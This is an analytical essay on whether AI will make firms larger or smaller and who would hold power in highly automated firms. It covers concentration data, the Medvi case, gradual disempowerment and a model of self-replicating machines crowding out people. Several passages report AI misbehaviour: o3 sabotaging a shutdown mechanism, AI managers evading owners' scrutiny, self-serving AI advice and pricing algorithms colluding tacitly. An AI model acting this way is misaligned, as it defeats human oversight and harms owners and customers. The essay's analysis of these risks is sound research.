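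Later data point the other way. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Xiupeng Wang found that American firms that invest heavily in IT tend to become larger, and that their sales grow more than their headcount. One explanation is that software lets a company copy a good way of working. In *Investing in the IT That Makes a Competitive Difference* (2008), for example, Andrew McAfee and Brynjolfsson described how the pharmacy chain CVS moved an insurance check to an earlier step in filling prescriptions, built the change into its software and had it running in more than 4,000 shops within about a year.

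The two findings could both be true, because computers made it easier to buy from suppliers and also easier for a successful company to replicate its operations. The 1994 study covers a period before most companies had the internet, when the second effect may have been weaker. AI agents would strengthen both effects, so the history of computing gives little support to predictions of AI's effect on firm size that rely on transaction costs alone. It better supports the expectation that sales will grow faster than headcount.

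### Concentration and the first studies of AI

Large companies have taken a growing share of American business in the computer age. In work that led to *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues calculated the share of an industry's sales made by its four largest firms. Between 1982 and 2012, that share rose from 38% to 43% in the average manufacturing industry and from about 15% to about 30% in retail. Concentration increased more in sales than in employment.

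But the trend is much older than computers. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s.

Economists disagree about why concentration has risen, and IT is only one plausible cause among several. Autor and colleagues argue that customers have moved to the most productive firms, partly because technology makes it easier to compare sellers. Kwon and colleagues find that concentration rose most in industries that invested more in research and IT, which suggests that fixed costs favour big companies. Thomas Philippon, in *The Great Reversal* (2019), puts more of the blame on weak antitrust enforcement and on rules that keep new competitors out. National figures can also be misleading. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg,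 Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found in 2021 that concentration had fallen in many local markets while it rose nationally, because a chain that opens in a new town adds a competitor there.

Studies of AI itself mostly show large firms gaining. *AI Adoption in America* (2024), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, reported that fewer than 6% of American firms used AI in the late 2010s, but most very large firms did. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues, used résumés to count workers with AI skills. Firms that invested more in such workers during the 2010s later grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they created more new products. The growth was concentrated among firms that were already large.

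Successful companies can afford more AI specialists, so growth might lead to AI hiring rather than the reverse. Babina and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the supply of AI graduates from universities that each firm already hired from, and they found similar results. But the AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions and needed a lot of a company's own data, which favoured big companies, whereas anyone with a credit card can rent a language model.

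Research on language models has so far found clearer changes in whom firms hire than in how large they are. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger followed about 285,000 American firms. After 2022, those that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior workers relative to firms that did not, mostly because they slowed their hiring. Employing fewer juniors would reduce a firm's headcount, but its sales and range of activities could still be growing.

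### The one-person billion-dollar company

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known prediction about tiny firms. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* reports that in early 2024 he told Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. He said such a company "would have been unimaginable without AI".

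The prediction is ambiguous. "Billion-dollar company" usually refers to what investors would pay for the business, but some people now apply it to annual sales. "One person" could mean one founder, one employee or only one human doing any of the work. Tiny companies could also reach billion-dollar valuations before language models existed. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012.

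The leading candidate of 2026 is Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, says Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in 2024 with $20,000. He used AI to write the software, make the advertisements and answer customers. In 2025, Medvi had sales of $401 million and a profit of $65 million. The Times checked both figures against the company's accounts. In April 2026, Medvi was on track for $1.8 billion in sales that year, and Altman told the Times that he seemed to have won his bet.

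Medvi does not meet a strict version of the test. The $1.8 billion is projected sales, not a valuation, and no investor has valued the company because it has never raised outside money. For Medvi to be worth $1 billion, a buyer would have to pay about 15 times its 2025 profit, which is possible for a company growing this fast. Gallagher also doesn't run it alone. He employs his brother and pays two contract engineers, a law firm, an accounting firm and media agencies.

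Above all, Medvi outsources most of the work of a pharmacy business. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provide the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. They also took over customer calls after Medvi's chatbot had passed more than a thousand callers to Gallagher's phone. Of the $401 million that customers paid, Medvi spent about $336 million, mainly on platform fees, marketing and software. The Star compares Medvi with Hims & Hers, a rival that had 2,442 employees and sales of $2.4 billion in 2025. Medvi's sales per employee were about 200 times higher, but this ratio leaves out the people who work for Medvi's suppliers.

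The growth is also poor evidence of what AI can do for an honest business. The trade journalist Brian Buntz reports in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent Medvi a warning letter six weeks before the profile appeared. The FDA wrote that Medvi's marketing falsely implied the regulator had approved or evaluated the company's drugs. Medvi replied that the website cited in the letter belonged to an outside marketing agency and that it had never received a letter, although the letter bears its name. Buntz also found more than 5,000 active Facebook advertisements for Medvi, many of them in the names of doctors who apparently do not exist. Gallagher has said that affiliates place perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising and that the company works to remove such advertisements.

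Medvi was also selling copies of patented drugs, which American law allows pharmacies to mix only in certain circumstances, such as a shortage. By February 2025 the FDA had declared the shortages over. AI made the advertising cheap, but strong demand and a legal gap probably explain much of the sales.

The other candidates have much smaller verified figures. Maor Shlomo started the app-building company Base44 alone and sold it to Wix in June 2025 for about $80 million, when it had eight employees. Ben Broca, who has no employees, sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. He has raised $30 million and was on track in July 2026 for $10 million in sales that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarised in *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026).

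### Small companies on top of large ones

One-person companies are multiplying, though none has yet passed the billion-dollar test. An analysis by the payments company Stripe found thousands of one-person businesses on its platform with more than $1 million in sales. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with more than $10 million tripled. These figures cover only Stripe's customers, and some of the growth may come from businesses that moved to Stripe. But US Census Bureau data fit the same pattern. Applications to start businesses that plan to hire have been roughly flat, while applications for those that don't have risen.

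AI start-ups with a few dozen people sell a lot for their size. Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from written descriptions, announced in July 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annualised revenue with 45 employees, or about $2.2 million per employee. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it can overstate what a young company will earn in a year. Large companies can also have high revenue per employee. Nvidia, the chipmaker, had about 36,000 employees in its 2025 financial year and sold about $3.6 million per employee.

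A very small company can have large sales because it only finds customers and takes their money, and rents everything else. The things it rents often have high fixed costs, such as a trained AI model or a network of doctors licensed in many states. A supplier that has paid those costs once can serve thousands of small customers cheaply, so suppliers tend to be few and large. Shahidi and colleagues argue that because training AI models is expensive, the agent business is likely to become as concentrated as the model business if agent companies need to own their models to compete. A boom in tiny firms could therefore come with rising concentration among their suppliers.

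Depending on suppliers in this way carries risks. Buntz reports that a class-action complaint against OpenLoop describes Medvi as one of dozens of storefronts that sell through OpenLoop's network. In January 2026 an attacker broke into OpenLoop's systems and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. A storefront cannot fix such a breach itself. Suppliers can also take much of the profit. Broca was losing money on many of his customers because of what he paid to use Anthropic's Claude.

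He responded by switching to free Chinese models. A small company is in a much weaker position when its supplier has no close substitute. Small companies also have to worry about imitators, because a business that one person can easily start with AI may be just as easy to copy. According to the Journal's report, this worries Troy Johnston, who has no employees and makes a profit of about $3,000 a month from an app about credit-card benefits. If copying proves that easy, many one-person companies will struggle to keep their profits, and more of the money will go to their customers or to suppliers that nobody can replace.

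## Who would hold power if automated firms became vastly larger?

A supplier that nobody can replace has power over more than profits. In a very large automated firm, that power would belong first to whoever directs the firm, and the owners might not be the ones directing it.

### Owners who cannot judge their managers

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel concedes that one principal-agent problem would get worse. AI managers would know everything that happens in the firm, while outside shareholders would still know "roughly nothing".

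Shareholders would keep their legal powers, including electing the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, so a firm there could automate all its management and still have a human board. Auditors could confirm the money is in the bank, and courts could order the firm to hand over records or pay damages. An AI firm might leave better records than a human one, because it could log every instruction. But that advantage would shrink if its AIs exchanged internal numerical states, as Patel suggests, because people can't read them.

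As a firm grew vastly larger, its owners would find it much harder to check whether its managers had made good decisions. Suppose an AI manager reports a profit of $10 billion but had rejected a plan that would have earned $12 billion. Auditors can confirm the $10 billion, but the accounts don't show the missing $2 billion. American courts would rarely help, because they generally do not second-guess business decisions that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information. The best evidence would be the results of similar companies, but a firm that had absorbed its rivals would leave its owners without that comparison.

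AI could also help the owners. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that AI could be more transparent than people, because people may be able to verify that a system works in a particular way. But he said they need a way to test an AI's advice before they rely on it. If someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends a rule that favours OpenAI, they have reason to doubt the answer. A board that asked the firm's central AI to assess its own performance would have the same problem. The board could use an auditing model from another developer, but it would have to test that model too.

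*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities called A-corps for AI agents, points to another safeguard. An A-corp's human owner has no reason to let an AI spend the company's assets on private goals that diverge from the owner's. This works only if the owner notices and the AI accepts being overruled. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down.

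### From large firms to political power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which economic centralisation could concentrate political power. First, large firms can afford more lobbying, and the pair cite research which found that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Second, a firm whose AI answers people's questions and summarises their news influences what they know about politics, which applies to a company like Google or OpenAI but not to an automated steelmaker. Third, if AI reduces the rewards for learning, people may invest less in education, which is associated with political participation and stable democracy. They call this last effect an open question. They also think the political danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account.

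In all three cases, the government still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future where it doesn't to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. These states gain much less from good schools and roads than a government that taxes wages, which collects more when its citizens are more productive. If AI did most of the work, governments would live on taxes from AI companies and have the same weak incentive to look after their people.

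Oil states have a mixed record of sharing their wealth. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Yet child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers decide how much to share based on the threats they see to their own survival. Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil.

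Norway already had elections and courts when it found oil, and many rich countries would also have them when advanced AI arrives. This is a serious objection to the intelligence curse, but Norway is an incomplete test of that theory. Oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the state still depends heavily on the rest of the economy. Drago and Laine also expect AI to replace soldiers and officials, which would remove much of the threat that makes an autocrat share.

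*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI models process, before governments lose their incentive to act. Acting early makes sense if the incentive argument is right, though the paper overstates the resource curse by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But a government that relied on a token tax would itself be a kind of rentier state, so citizens would also need a secure claim on the money.

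### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from governments to the economy and culture. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions cannot function without their work. For more than a century, about 60% of American output went to pay for labour, and workers spent much of that income on things they wanted. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and production would shift to serve whoever spent it.

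No AI has to seek power for people to lose control of the economy. A company that insists on close human oversight makes slower decisions than its rivals and loses business to them. Those rivals then have more money to lobby for rules that favour automation. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

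*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while firms still needed many workers, those workers would keep their bargaining power. If they did lose their jobs, those who owned shares or land would still have an income, but most people's main asset is their ability to work.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a model in which ordinary competition produces the severe outcome. Small firms maximise profit and take market prices as given. People own the firms and the electricity and can unplug any machine. Each machine makes some goods for people and some new machines, and it loads its own software onto every machine it builds. A machine lasts for one round of production, so an efficient one builds exactly one successor and devotes the rest of its output to people.

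Suppose a software error creates machines that build slightly more than one successor each. If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, the efficient outcome can survive. Faulty machines sell for less, firms give them less electricity, and they die out. But if buyers have only a noisy measure of how many machines each one built, a faulty line spreads whenever

h × G(1 + a − h) > 1

Here h is the number of successors, a is the largest possible measurement error, and G gives the chance that the reading still looks normal. The condition assumes the worst case for the faulty line, in which buyers destroy all the offspring of any machine with an abnormal reading.

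Suppose the largest measurement error is 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. Buyers catch a machine that builds 1.05 successors 12.5% of the time, so it leaves 0.92 successors on average and its line shrinks. They catch a machine that builds 1.01 only 0.5% of the time, so it leaves about 1.005 and its line grows. Ely and Szentes prove that, however precise the measurement, some excess over one successor is always small enough to spread. In the only stable outcome, machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

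The result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart perfectly, and on how measurement errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 machine 5% of the time, and its line could shrink. A firm could also install software on each new machine from a tested master copy, which would stop errors from passing down the line. That safeguard is weaker when AI systems design and train their successors, because each generation is then new.

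The model also doesn't show how quickly any of this would happen. In the example, the faulty line could take about 140 generations to double, and there is no government to cut off the power in the meantime. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich criticise a different evolutionary argument, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, that selection will give AIs a drive for self-preservation and dominance. They reply that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. The machines in Ely and Szentes's model don't need such a drive, but they must inherit their software faithfully, which developers may be able to prevent.

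### Whether one firm could pull ahead

Dai's argument about economies of scale does not by itself imply that one firm or country would dominate. If many firms or countries have similar AI, each can staff itself with copies of a single system, so none gains on the others. On this view, power becomes concentrated only when one of them also has much more capable AI.

This reply is weaker if returns keep rising with size, as they do in the economic model by Imas and colleagues once AI coordination passes the threshold of 1. A company with twice as many chips as a rival would then produce more than twice as much, even if both ran the same AI model, so having more money could give a company the same kind of advantage as having a more capable model.

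A lead in capability may also be brief. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that rivals can match a leading model about six months later at a fraction of the cost. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million. That figure excludes research costs, but Goldstein and Salib note that later entrants can reuse the published methods. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Capability rises slowly with computing power, so a company that accepts a slightly weaker model can also save a lot of money.

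They are writing about the market for AI models, not automated firms in general. A competitor with an equally good model would still lack its rival's data and patents. A six-month lead could also become a much larger advantage if AI speeds up research, as Patel expects.

Goldstein and Salib also show that enormous firms can still compete fiercely. In one scenario for 2045, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual sales but keep only 1%, or $100 billion, as profit. Customers would receive most of the gains because of competition. Yet whoever managed one of these companies would direct about $10 trillion of spending a year, and Goldstein and Salib describe the companies as "immensely powerful".

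### What law and shared ownership could change

Merger control would do little about a firm that grew by copying its own workers, because American law generally allows a company to become dominant by outperforming its rivals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that governments can also order a company to separate its businesses or require it to let customers take their data to a competitor. Rules that require people to make certain decisions do less to limit size, since one company could employ every licensed doctor it needs.

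The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want governments to act early against concentration in AI, for instance by regulating prices or building a public alternative. Goldstein and Salib answer that the best policy for now may be to do nothing, because price regulation would slow innovation. Their case rests on low prices and rapid improvement, but an industry that offers its customers both can still have too much influence over a government.

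Public funds and widely held shares would spread the income from AI, but the amount would depend on competition. In the 2045 scenario, the four companies' combined profit is $400 billion, or about $44 a year for each of nine billion people. If the same companies had enough market power to keep 30% of their sales as profit, each person's share would be about $1,300 a year. A public fund is therefore most valuable when competition has failed. It would also give citizens little control, because the fund's managers would know no more about the AI managers' decisions than other shareholders do.

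### One giant, several giants or many firms

The dangers depend on how many firms there are, and some of them get worse as the number rises.

| Worry | One dominant firm | Several giants | Many AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners cannot compare managers' results | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Lobbying and control of information | Severe | Severe where the giants want the same thing | Mild, unless they share a supplier |
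| Governments no longer need workers | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Rivalry drives out human oversight | Mild | Severe | Severe |
| Self-copying AI crowds out human consumption | Depends on the firm's own controls | Possible | Closest to the Ely–Szentes model |

If there were several giant firms, customers could choose between them and owners could compare them, but the firms might not compete as hard as their number suggests. Hadfield and Koh report that pricing algorithms in experiments have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and that there is similar evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. Competition law mostly targets agreements between companies, and in these cases there may be no agreement. The giants would also share an interest in opposing taxes on AI.

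If there were many AI-run firms, no single company could dictate prices or policy. But each would face pressure to remove the people who slow it down, and together they could leave governments with no economic need for workers. Competition authorities would have little reason to object, because such an economy could look fully competitive.
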